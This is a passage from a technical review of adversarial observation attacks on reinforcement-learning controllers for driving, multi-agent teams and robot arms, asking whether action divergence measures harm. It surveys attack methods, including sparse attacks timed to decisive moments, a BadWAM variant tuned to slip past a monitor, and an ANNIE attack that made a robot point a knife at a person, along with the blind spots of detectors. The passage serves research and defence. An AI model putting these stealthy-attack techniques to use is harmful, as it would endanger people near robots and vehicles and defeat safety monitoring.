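When several agents cooperate, a large change in one agent's actions may also have little effect because the others compensate. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied attacks that alter the observations of only some agents in a team. They show that if the team is right at its safety limit and the unaffected agents still have some influence over the cost, those agents can cancel a small cost increase caused by the attack, which they call "cooperative resistance".

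The MinMax attack accounts for how the other agents respond. It first chooses target actions for the attacked agents that maximise a critic's estimate, assuming the other agents make the small adjustment that best counters those actions. It then searches for observations that produce those actions. One version uses the cost critic and another uses the reward critic.

In the main test, six agents control parts of two simulated robot hands, which turn two objects around each other. The cost rises by 1 for each step on which one particular finger exceeds its permitted range. The table gives the average cost when three of the six agents are attacked, for policies trained with four different algorithms. The last column gives results for the stronger version of MinMax.

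| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 50.1 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 117.9 | 129.8 |

MAPPO-Lag incurred no cost under MAD and a cost of 21.4 under MinMax. Its reward under MAD was 615, almost the same as the 619 without an attack, so either the team tolerated the changed actions or the actions hardly changed. MinMax found changes that raised the cost within the budget, so a successful search for the largest change should have produced changes at least as large.

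On WCMASAC, MAD more than doubled the cost, from 7.2 to 16.2. It raised the cost slightly more than the maximum-reward attack did and twice as much as random noise did. When only one or two agents were attacked, MAD raised the cost to about 9. MAD also raised the cost considerably on HASAC-Lag and MACPO, but random noise raised it more on both. On MACPO, noise did almost exactly as much damage as MinMax, so choosing a harmful direction helped little there.

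The differences between the critic-based attacks are small compared with the spread in each attack's results. On MAPPO-Lag, for example, the averages for MinMax and the maximum-cost attack differ by less than 3, while both standard deviations are over 9. The gap between zero and roughly 20 is much easier to trust.

An attack on MAPPO-Lag may also have raised a trained policy's return without breaking a limit. With one agent under attack, the maximum-reward attack raised the average reward from 619 to 636, and the cost stayed at zero. But the standard deviation of the reward is 47, so the rise could be due to chance.

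In Zhu and colleagues' second task, six agents control the body of a running robot that must avoid moving obstacles. As the researchers attacked more agents, MAD increased the cost less consistently than the critic-based attacks did. It also often made the reward collapse, while the critic-based attacks preserved it better.

### An attacker with only recordings

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks need the policy network and a critic for it, which an outsider usually won't have. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task.

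The attacker trains a substitute policy in the simulator, and a model that separates the states in the safe recordings from the states the substitute reaches. This model gives a high score to states unlike those in the recordings. Another model, trained on the recordings, predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that would make the substitute policy move to a high-scoring state, then feeds the real policy the same perturbed observation.

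Fan and colleagues tested this on four policies that Liu and colleagues released and on a driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator. On the drone's Run task, the average cost rose from 8.7 at the smallest attack budget to 256 at the largest, out of 300 steps. The return also rose, from 829 to 964. Both returns were below the 1,137 the policy earned without an attack, so the attack wasn't stealthy in Liu and colleagues' sense. But judging by lost return would make the largest-budget attack seem milder than the smallest, although its cost was about 30 times higher.

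On MetaDrive, the return fell only 4%, from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 at the largest budget, while the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9. This cost counts only steps where the vehicle's speed exceeds 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road add nothing to it, and they can keep the total down because they end the episode.

Fan and colleagues also ran a version of the attack in which the scoring model gave no meaningful direction. They shuffled the labels marking which states came from the safe recordings and retrained the model on them. They kept the search method and the budget the same. In this test the attacker could use the real policy's gradients, and each average covers 20 episodes.

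| Task | No attack | Random noise | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.1 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The correct labels raised the cost 1.4 to 4.6 times as much as the shuffled ones did. This is better evidence that direction matters than a comparison of MAD with the maximum-cost attack, because the correct-label and shuffled-label versions differ in fewer ways. However, the correct labels may also have changed the actions more, and Fan and colleagues didn't measure this.

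Their experiment with a physical robot gave a different result. A small car drove 300-step segments of an indoor track while the attacks altered the compressed camera image and the speed and turning readings that its policy received. The safety-directed attack, which had access to the policy's gradients, drove the car off the track in all 5 segments, as did an attack that maximised the squared difference in actions. Fan and colleagues also measured the share of steps on which the car exceeded a speed or turning limit, and they included in that share any steps left undriven because the car had gone off the track. The share was 82% for the safety-directed attack and 84% for the action-difference attack, compared with about 9% without an attack.

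On a narrow track, a large steering error in either direction takes the car off the road, so an attacker has little need to know which direction is worse. Both attacks also came close to the worst possible result, so neither could do much better than the other. An attack guided by the car's cost critic was less effective, and the car left the road in 3 of 10 segments. The critic's output hardly changed within the budget, and following it mainly reduced the throttle.

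When the attacker had only the substitute policy, direction mattered more. The safety-directed attack caused exits in 17 of 19 segments, compared with 6 of 15 for the version of MAD that maximised KL divergence and 4 of 10 for the version that maximised the squared difference in actions.

### How much divergence did the attacks cause?

None of these four papers reports the divergence its attacks reached, so the case against divergence as a measure of broken safety limits depends on MAD's objective. If MAD's search on Car-Run succeeded, it changed the actions at least as much as the maximum-cost attack would have in the same states, yet the cost was 0.04, compared with 184 under the maximum-cost attack. That would contradict the claim that the most divergent perturbation is the most harmful.

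MAD's search may not have fully succeeded. Liu and colleagues gave it 60 steps per observation, compared with 200 for the critic-based attacks. The search, which they took from Zhang and colleagues, adds random noise at every step, so it should at least have moved away from the clean observation, where the gradient of KL is zero. The large loss of reward on Car-Circle confirms that it changed the policy's behaviour there. Zhu and colleagues' version of MAD maximises the squared distance between actions, which can favour a different perturbation than KL does when the policy is more random in some directions than in others.

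It is much less clear that divergence and cost are uncorrelated. Under the maximum-cost attack, the car soon reaches speeds that it would never reach under MAD, and the car's policy may be more sensitive to tampering at those speeds. If so, the average KL over the whole drive could be higher under the maximum-cost attack. Ranking the two attacks by recorded divergence would then give the same order as ranking them by cost.

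Liu and colleagues also varied the budget, and cost generally rose with it for the other attacks but not for MAD. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the greatest possible KL in a state cannot fall as the budget grows. Divergence and cost may therefore rise together as a single cost-seeking attack gets stronger, even if divergence is a poor way to compare that attack with MAD.

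The bound for harmful events gives a minimum for the divergence on Car-Run. Cost is never negative and averages 0.16 in clean episodes, so at most 0.16% of them can have a cost of 100 or more. Under the maximum-cost attack, nearly every episode had a cost that high. If the car draws its actions at random from the policy, the total KL over an attacked episode must have been at least ln(1/0.0016), or about 6.4. Spread evenly over 200 steps, that is about 0.03 per step, equivalent to shifting the mean of a single normally distributed action by a quarter of its standard deviation.

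## Can an attack do harm while the divergence stays small?

A KL value for a whole episode is usually an average over its steps, and an average can hide a short attack. Take a 1,000-step drive in which an attack changes the car's actions only during ten decisive steps before a junction, with a KL divergence of 2 at each. The average is

(10 × 2 + 990 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.02

For a steering policy with a standard deviation of 1°, a shift of 0.2° at every step gives the same average divergence, and the passengers might never notice it. The average also depends on the length of the drive. If the drive lasts 10,000 steps, the same ten steps give an average of only 0.002.

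The table compares these two attacks with two others, using the KL from attacked to clean.

| Attack on a 1,000-step drive | Average KL | Largest KL | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 2 at ten steps before a junction | 0.02 | 2 | 20 |
| Steering shifted by 0.2° at every step | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Probability of driving into traffic raised from 0.001 to 0.5 at one step | 0.0028 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmless lane preference reversed once | 0.0045 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

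The attack in the third row causes a crash in about half of all drives, yet it has the lowest average and total KL. Reporting the largest KL would reveal the short attacks but also make the harmless lane change look like the worst of the four. The total doesn't distinguish the attack during the ten steps before the junction from the faint steering shift.

### What the guarantees allow

This is all consistent with the bounds on harm, which allow a lot of harm at these values. The event bound allows a collision probability to rise from 0.001 to 1 at a total KL of 6.9, and a total KL of 20 is well above that.

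*Critical-State RL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, also uses the total. It gives an upper bound of √2 · Rmax · √K on how much policy changes outside a selected phase of the task can alter the return. Here K is the KL summed over the steps outside that phase, and the return lies between −Rmax and Rmax. No policy change can alter the return by more than 2Rmax, so the bound is informative only if K is below 2. Over 1,000 steps, that means an average KL below 0.002 per step, far less than any that Wang and colleagues measured.

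Some of the bounds on lost return use a discounted average, which can hide a late attack even more. At γ = 0.99, ten steps with a KL of 2 give a discounted average of 0.19 if they come at the start of the drive, but only 0.0013 if they begin at step 500. For the later attack, the best of the earlier bounds guarantees that the car loses no more than a quarter of the possible range of return. This guarantee holds because the car has already earned over 99% of its discounted return by step 500. But a crash at step 500 is as serious as a crash at step 1. The event bound avoids this problem because it counts every step equally.

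### Attacks at chosen moments

The idea of attacking only when it matters is almost as old as research on attacking learned policies. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with Pong. A wrong move has no consequence while the ball is far from the paddle, because the agent has time to correct it, but the same mistake loses the point when the ball is about to arrive.

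To find such moments, they measured the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" (Lin et al., 2017) describes an attack made only when the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold. The rationale is that a well-trained agent has a strong preference only when the choice matters. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps on average reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. If the attacked steps had the same KL in both cases, the selective attack would do the same damage with a quarter of the average KL. Qu and colleagues later found that attacking about 1% of frames was enough to defeat a DQN agent on Breakout.

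Driving gives a clearer case of harm. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, simulated a car turning left across traffic, in episodes of at most 30 steps. They trained an adversary to cause collisions by tampering with the car's observations on no more than five steps. At the smallest budget they tested, the collision rate of a policy trained with PPO rose from 0% to 82%. The car's average speed also rose, from 13.0 to 13.4 metres per second, so a measure of driving efficiency would have improved slightly.

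Wei and colleagues did not report the KL their attack caused, but they designed their defence to allow for the averaging problem. It keeps the average KL over attacked steps below 0.1, leaving out the other steps because they expected those to "dilute" the constraint. With five attacked steps out of 30, the same limit on an average over the whole episode would have permitted a KL of 0.6 at each attacked step.

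Concentrating an attack on part of the observation can have a similar effect. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread the perturbation over all its sensor readings, the robot wandered a little but reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings from the front, it ran into hazards and never got there. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attack to succeed, based on total variation (TV). These are empty because they compare TV with the sum of the changes in probability over all actions, which is always zero.

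Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard for timed attacks on single frames to build up an effect, because an agent's memory smooths out an isolated change to one image. Memory might instead carry a brief disturbance forward and amplify it, and Zhang and colleagues included attacks on every nth frame in the *ARB4WM* benchmark partly to test this.

### Finding the states that matter

A state is critical if the choice of action there affects the outcome. *Drowning in Routine* counts every non-routine state as critical, and defines the decision density, ρ, as the expected share of steps in an episode that are critical. If an attack causes a KL divergence of k at every critical step and none elsewhere, the average KL divergence is roughly ρk. In the example of ten decisive steps, ρ is 0.01.

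The definition covers only actions that the policy might take. This suits a paper about how agents learn from their own choices, but it can miss states that matter to an attacker. A policy that always brakes at the junction has only one possible action there, so the state counts as routine no matter how dangerous it would be to keep driving. A definition for studying attacks would need to include every action that an attack could cause.

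It is also hard to recognise critical states from the action distribution alone. Lin and colleagues treat a strong preference as the sign of a critical state, whereas *CARL* (2025), which trains agents for multi-step tasks, looks for states where the agent gives similar probabilities to several actions, and reports that this was more common in critical states. Both rules can be right for their own agents. An agent may spread its probability evenly because all the actions are equally good, or because it hasn't learned which one is good.

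Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of Lin and colleagues' measure against a direct measure they call true criticality. This is the reward an agent is expected to lose if it takes n random actions in a row and then continues normally. They measured it by saving the state of a game and repeating the test many times from that state. How critical a state is depends on how long the interference lasts. In the shooting game Beamrider, a single random action rarely made much difference, but 16 in a row usually did.

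The gap in preference was only a weak and noisy indicator of true criticality. In Pong, one agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations, giving them moderate scores even though a mistake there was harmful. Grushin and colleagues could still use the measure to estimate a safety margin, the number of consecutive random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. For one Beamrider agent, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses.

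Random actions can understate the danger from an attacker. If only one of ten actions causes a crash, a random choice crashes the car one time in ten, while an attack might produce that action every time. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also uses random actions, but trains a second policy to choose the states in which to insert them. This policy learns to reduce the agent's total reward as much as possible while replacing only a limited number of actions, and the states it selects count as critical. Both methods measure consequences, so they need a reward signal and many test runs.

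### Divergence as an alarm

A system in operation also cannot compute the usual score, because the score requires the true observation and a car under attack receives only the false one. If the car had the true observation as well, it could use that to drive.

One way around this is to estimate the true observation. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) trains a model to predict the current image from earlier images and actions. It then compares the policy's action distributions on the predicted and received images, and treats a large difference as a sign of attack. The comparison is less reliable when the prediction is inaccurate.

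Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid the problem with their Action Distribution Divergence Detector, which uses only the sequence of actions, not the images, and so doesn't compare responses to the same state. It relies on an agent's action patterns, such as how often "up" follows "up" in Pong, being similar from one clean episode to the next.

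The detector first estimates the probability of each action given the previous action, using 12 clean episodes. It then uses another 24 clean episodes to measure how high the KL divergence between a single episode's statistics and these estimates normally rises, and sets its threshold at or near the top of that range. During operation, it updates the current episode's statistics at every step. It ignores an initial period, when there are too few actions for a stable estimate, and then raises an alarm if the KL divergence stays above the threshold for enough of a set window. In Pong, the initial period was 400 steps and the window was 200.

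Tekgul and Marchal tested the detector against five attacks on each of three agents per game. In Pong, it caught every attack without a false alarm. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and agent. In the other three, it raised no false alarms but detected only 80%, 50% and 60% of the attacked episodes. The attacks in those three changed few actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some episodes, so the overall pattern of actions stayed close to normal. In at least one of the three, the agent's return also stayed high, so some of the missed attacks did little damage.

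The detector had a different weakness in Breakout, where attacked episodes could end after only 112 steps. It had to decide early, when the statistics of a clean episode are also far from the learned ones. For the agent trained with DQN, about 30% of the alarms were false in the tests of four attacks. In the test of the fifth attack, 80% were false and the detector caught only 20% of the attacked episodes.

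These scores come from ten episodes per combination, and Tekgul and Marchal tuned the settings for each game and agent to get the best results. An attack the designers had not seen might be harder to catch, and attackers can also make an attack look statistically normal. A change of circumstances could cause a false alarm, since a car in unusually heavy traffic brakes more often than it did in its clean runs, even if nobody is tampering with its sensors.

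The detector's designers acknowledge that it suits attacks that last for the whole episode. The five tampered steps in Wei and colleagues' simulation would be over long before a 400-step initial period ended. Even a much faster alarm that monitored only actions would have trouble with the single-step attack at the junction. The event bound applies to the alarm sounding as well as to a collision. If such an alarm sounds in 1% of clean drives, a total KL of 2.8 allows it to catch at most about 73% of attacked ones. It also cannot react until the car has started to drive into traffic.

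When an alarm comes in time, its value depends on what the system can safely do next. Tekgul and Marchal stopped games of Pong as soon as the detector raised an alarm, which prevented the agent from losing any of them, but a car on a motorway can't always stop safely.

### Evidence of tampering

KL divergence measures how much evidence each action gives, on average, that the policy is under attack. The attack on the ten steps before the junction and the 0.2° steering shift both have a total KL of 20. For either attack, an ideal observer who knew the normal and attacked action distributions at every step would on average gain evidence equivalent to odds of nearly 500 million to one. The two attacks are therefore about equally conspicuous to such an observer, though only one of them is likely to cause a crash.

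An alarm also avoids some of the problems that make divergence a poor measure of harm. It compares a policy with its own clean behaviour, so its threshold can allow for how random that policy normally is, and it doesn't have to rank attacks by severity. For the harmless lane change, an alarm is correct because someone has tampered with the observations, but a harm score of 4.5 is misleading.

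## Do action differences predict crashes and failures in driving and robot models?

Testing every new self-driving model on the road would be slow and dangerous, so developers need a substitute for crash statistics. Several substitutes measure how far a car's actions or planned path depart from a reference, and some researchers have compared these measures with simulated collisions. The driving studies below concern ordinary mistakes by detectors and policies, with no attacker. A measure that predicts crashes caused by ordinary mistakes could still fail under attack, because an attacker can search for the cases it misses.

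### Scoring a detector by how it changes the plan

In many driving systems a detector locates the surrounding vehicles and people, and a planner then chooses a path. Failing to detect a distant parked car rarely matters, while a false detection directly ahead can make the car brake hard. Standard detection scores treat the two errors much alike. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), which compares the planner's output for the true objects with its output for the detected ones:

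PKL = Σ_Δ KL( p(x at time t+Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at time t+Δ | detected objects) )

Here x is the car's position. The planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded trajectories. It gives the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square around its current position, at quarter-second intervals over about four seconds. PKL is therefore closely related to action divergence, but it uses planned positions instead of actions.

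The derivation of PKL starts from the KL divergence between the futures of all road users over a few seconds. It then assumes that nobody reacts to anyone else during that time, so every term except the car's own cancels. This makes PKL easy to compute, but it leaves out the driver behind, who has to react when the car brakes for an object that isn't there.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles from a scene, PKL was higher if the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the standard nuScenes Detection Score hardly changed. For 75 scenes where the two scores disagreed, they also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task. No car drove with any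 of these errors, so the test measured whether PKL matches human judgement, not whether it predicts crashes.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that the correlation between a change in behaviour and its consequences is weak or even negative in many common cases. In one of their examples, a car makes a long detour around a traffic cone that its detector has misplaced, which only delays it. In another, a detection error causes a slight swerve, and the car hits the real cone. They support the claim with drawings and do not measure the correlation.

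Their alternative, TIP, uses the planner's own utility function. Suppose a cone is outside the car's path. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the path is clear and −10 if the car would hit the cone, and braking hard always has a utility of −5. Given the cone's true position, driving on is better by 5. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, driving on is worse by 5. The TIP score is the change in this difference, −10. When there are several alternatives, TIP compares the originally best action with each of them and uses the largest drop in the difference.

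The two scores differ when a car travelling at 14 metres per second fails to detect a stationary vehicle. PKL is higher the closer the vehicle is. For a car that needs about 30 metres to stop, TIP is worst when the vehicle is 30 metres away, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit it even if it had detected it. TIP is therefore close to the definition of harm as a worse outcome than would otherwise have occurred, although braking at 25 metres would still have made the impact slower.

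Ten drivers compared the severity of errors in pairs of real scenarios, and their judgments favoured TIP over PKL by 61% to 39%. TIP can be large even when the car's behaviour doesn't change, for example when the detector reports two false cones beside its path. Li and Yang count this as an advantage, because the error has still disturbed the planner's reasoning. But an error that doesn't change how the car drives does no harm on that occasion.

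### Comparing changes in the plan with collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran the missing test of whether differences in planned paths predict crashes. They connected 16 detectors to the same planner and tested each on 36 routes in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. They also measured the average distance between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detected ones. Like PKL, this measure compares the two plans, but it uses distance instead of KL divergence.

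Across the 16 detectors, the correlation between this distance and the number of collisions was 0.77 (ignoring signs), so larger changes in the plan went with more crashes. But the correlation was higher, at 0.90, for average precision, a standard detection score that doesn't take the planner into account. A version of average precision that gave more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955.

The 16 detectors were eight designs, each at two stages of training, so they are fewer than 16 independent cases. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the distances using the same drives in which the collisions occurred. Predicting crashes from recordings of another driver is harder, because the recordings may not include the situations that a faulty detector gets the car into.

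### Steering error and actual driving

Models that turn camera images directly into steering commands usually face that harder problem. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 such models in CARLA and measured how far their steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives. They then had the models attempt 25 trips at each of several stages of training. The models controlled only the steering, and the expert supplied the throttle and brake.

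The table gives the absolute correlation between each error measure and the share of trips completed, in a town and weather that were not in the training data. For each measure, it covers only the half of the models with the lowest error.

| Error measure on recorded drives | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Same, with disturbances added to the recorded driving | 0.54 |
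| Same, with images from three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice between left, straight and right, front camera | 0.65 |

The choice of recordings mattered more than the formula. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, so their images resembled the view from a car that has started to go off course. A model that steers well from those views can recover from its own mistakes. This fits the performance difference lemma, which averages over the states the faulty car visits.

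Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models with similar average errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recorded drive, the crashing model made one large error during a turn that was not apparent in the average.

This steering error compares a model's steering with an expert's, whereas action divergence compares a policy's actions on true and false observations. Either measure can miss brief errors and off-course states when averaged over recordings.

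### Newer open-loop scores

Researchers call a test on recordings "open loop" because the model's actions don't affect what it sees next. Driving models have improved much since 2018, but the simplest open-loop scores have not become more reliable. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 variants of a newer driving model on CARLA routes with heavier traffic. They measured performance with the driving score, which multiplies the share of a route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The error in choosing between left, straight and right had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. Codevilla and colleagues' other leading measure, which counts steering errors that are large relative to the expert's steering angle, had a correlation of 0.56.

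Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in states where the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and recording how much its output varied. But in a test with a small remote-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, the unweighted action error tracked the driving score better.

Another approach is to check where the planned path would lead. The NAVSIM benchmark simulates four seconds of each plan and scores it on collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for models tested both on recordings and in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA. Across seven models, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human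 driver's path and driving score, but the figures in its table give a weaker correlation of −0.14. The model closest to the human driver's path had the second-worst driving score.

For the eight models with NAVSIM results, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. That is a large improvement, but much of it comes from progress along the route, which alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, and it barely separated the models because all eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The driving score also penalises slowness, so the 0.90 correlation does not measure how well NAVSIM predicts crashes. The most cautious model ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop.

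Open-loop error can help predict closed-loop failures when the models are similar. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop loss fell within one family of models, but not across different designs. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest path error also drove worst, but two better models ranked in a different order on the open-loop and closed-loop tests. Comparing several attacks on one policy is closer to comparing models from one family, so predicting failures from action differences may be easier there than these cross-model results suggest.

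The gap remained in late 2026. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports that gains on open-loop tests do not reliably carry over to closed-loop safety, and that training for open-loop scores can reduce safety margins in favour of progress. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that even NAVSIM's second version never shows a model the views that result from its own plan. Those views can be more dangerous than the recorded ones. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) found that times to collision were much shorter when a widely used driving model controlled the car than in the model's training data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives, which is the same problem as with the harmless lane change.

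### Action distance and failed tasks in BadWAM

Researchers have recorded both action changes and failures in attacks on robot models that take camera images and a written instruction. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked three world-action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Each time the robot planned its next movements, the attacker searched for a small change to the image, about 8/255 of the brightness range, that would maximize the average Euclidean distance between the robot's planned actions and those it would plan from the original image. This is the MAD attack with Euclidean distance in place of KL, and the attacker needed only the model's outputs.

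The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed, with 20 trials on each of 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 RoboTwin tasks.

| Model | LIBERO, clean | LIBERO, attacked | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs actions only | 96.5 | 43.1 | 92.1 | 84.4 |
| Predicts future and actions together | 98.1 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
| Predicts future first, then actions | 98.4 | 66.1 | 92.9 | 75.4 |

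Maximising action distance caused failures. But on LIBERO, random noise of the same size did nearly three quarters as much damage as the attack, lowering success to 71.0% for the second model and 75.2% for the third. A version of the attack that could use the models' gradients lowered success to 49.2% and 52.8%. A better search for large action changes therefore did more damage, although Li and colleagues don't report the action distance each method reached.

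The paper does report that action shifts were larger in failed episodes than in successful ones, and that the difference grew over time. This is the most direct evidence that action distance is associated with failure, but failure could also be partly causing the larger shifts. A robot that has knocked over its target is in an unfamiliar situation, where the model may be more sensitive to tampering. If failed episodes also last longer, they have more time to accumulate shifts. The paper gives no correlation or threshold that would show how well action distance separates failures from successes.

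A second experiment gives a different result. Li and colleagues added a penalty to the attack for changing the model's predicted future, so that a monitor watching those predictions would be less likely to notice it. On 12 RoboTwin tasks, the strongest penalty reduced the average action shift by 29%. Success ranged only from 84.2% to 88.3% across all settings, compared with 94.2% without an attack. With 120 episodes per setting, that range amounts to five episodes, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. On LIBERO, a large enough penalty did weaken the attack.

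All these figures count incomplete tasks. A robot that stops moving and one that throws a cup across the room both fail.

### When the policy outputs a sequence of actions

The LIBERO models in *BadWAM* plan a "chunk" of 32 actions at a time, each with seven numbers, and the robot carries out only part of the chunk before planning again. If it carries out 10 actions, changes to the other 22 never reach the arm, but they can account for most of the measured distance. An evaluator should therefore score only the actions the robot carries out.

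Action chunks also weaken the protection that feedback provides. If an attack pushes the gripper 1 mm to the left on each step of a 10-step chunk, the gripper is 1 cm off before the model can respond. Driving plans also cover several steps, and according to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a path can stay close to the recorded one and still be hard for the car's controller to follow.

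Comparing the steps of a chunk separately can miss a complete change of behaviour. Suppose a robot avoids an obstacle by going "left, left" or "right, right", each half the time. An attack changes these to "left, right" and "right, left", which lead into the obstacle. Left and right are still equally likely at each step, so the KL divergence at each step is zero. But between the distributions over whole chunks, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. PKL also compares each time step separately, though its quarter-second steps would catch most changes that a car could physically make.

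Many robot policies don't provide a formula for the probability of an action. They start from random noise and gradually turn it into a chunk of actions, so an evaluator can draw samples but can't easily calculate KL. The evaluator can instead measure the distance between one clean and one attacked sample, but some of that distance may come from the randomness. A robot that goes left or right equally often will produce large distances between samples even without an attack. Using the same starting noise for both samples removes this effect, but it compares only one pair of possible outcomes.

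Another option is to approximate the distribution by placing a small bell curve around each sample. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) does this to apply PKL to a deterministic planner, and derives an upper bound in which each squared distance is divided by 2h², where h is the width of the curve. The score therefore depends on the chosen h, just as it depends on the noise added to deterministic policies. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL because KL assumes that the controller is random, which it may not be.

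### Safety violations with little deviation in ANNIE

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a failed task is not necessarily a safety problem, and defines violations by what could hurt people or damage property. It sorts violations into three levels based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. A violation is "critical" if a robot holding a dangerous tool comes too close to a person, "dangerous" if the arm or an object moves too fast or the robot releases an object too early, and "risky" if the robot hits something it should not touch.

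They also record action deviation, but they treat a low value as a sign of a good attack because it makes the tampering harder to detect. This is the opposite of using divergence to measure harm. Their formula compares how far the attacked and original actions each lie from the average action in a dataset, so an attacked action on the opposite side of the average from the original, at the same distance, would count as no deviation.

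Huang and colleagues' attack uses a trained model to choose a harmful direction at each step, then alters the camera images to push the robot's action that way. They tested it on two robot policies, ACT and Baku, with 20 test sequences for each of nine simulated tasks. These are the results for four of the tasks.

| Task | Baku: violations | Baku: deviation | ACT: violations | ACT: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
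| Cut an apple with a knife | 70% | 2.08 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Open a box with scissors | 100% | 0.22 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Place a cup on a plate | 10% | 0.33 | 20% | 0.01 |
| Put a fork near a plate | 100% | 0.08 | 50% | 0.01 |

Averaged over all nine tasks, Baku's deviation was about 37 times ACT's, but its violation rate was only about a third higher (66% of trials compared with 50%). Across the tasks, the rank correlation between deviation and violations, calculated from the published table, was −0.25 for Baku and 0.12 for ACT. Nine tasks with different safety rules are only weak evidence about either correlation. Still, a deviation of 0.01 can accompany violations in every trial or in only a fifth of them.

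Task failure also predicted safety violations poorly. On the cup task, ACT failed every trial under attack but broke the safety rule in only 20% of them.

The direction of the change had a clearer effect. In an ablation test, attacks in random directions caused violations in 10% of trials, attacks in a fixed direction towards the person in 30%, and attacks guided by the trained model in 50%. In another test, attacking every frame and attacking about one frame in three both caused violations in every trial, but attacking fewer frames produced less deviation.

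Huang and colleagues also altered recorded images for a real robot that was supposed to cut an apple, then replayed the resulting actions on its arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. The robot was replaying actions, so it couldn't use new images to correct its course, as it could have in a closed-loop test.

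## Does training a policy to keep the divergence small make it safe?

Training a policy to keep divergence small usually helps it keep more of its reward under attack, but the effect on safety ranges from a large improvement to a clear deterioration. Researchers have trained many such policies and then attacked them with methods designed to reduce reward or break safety limits. If divergence were a sound proxy for harm, these policies should be hard to harm.

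### How the penalty works

The state-adversarial regulariser of Zhang and colleagues adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

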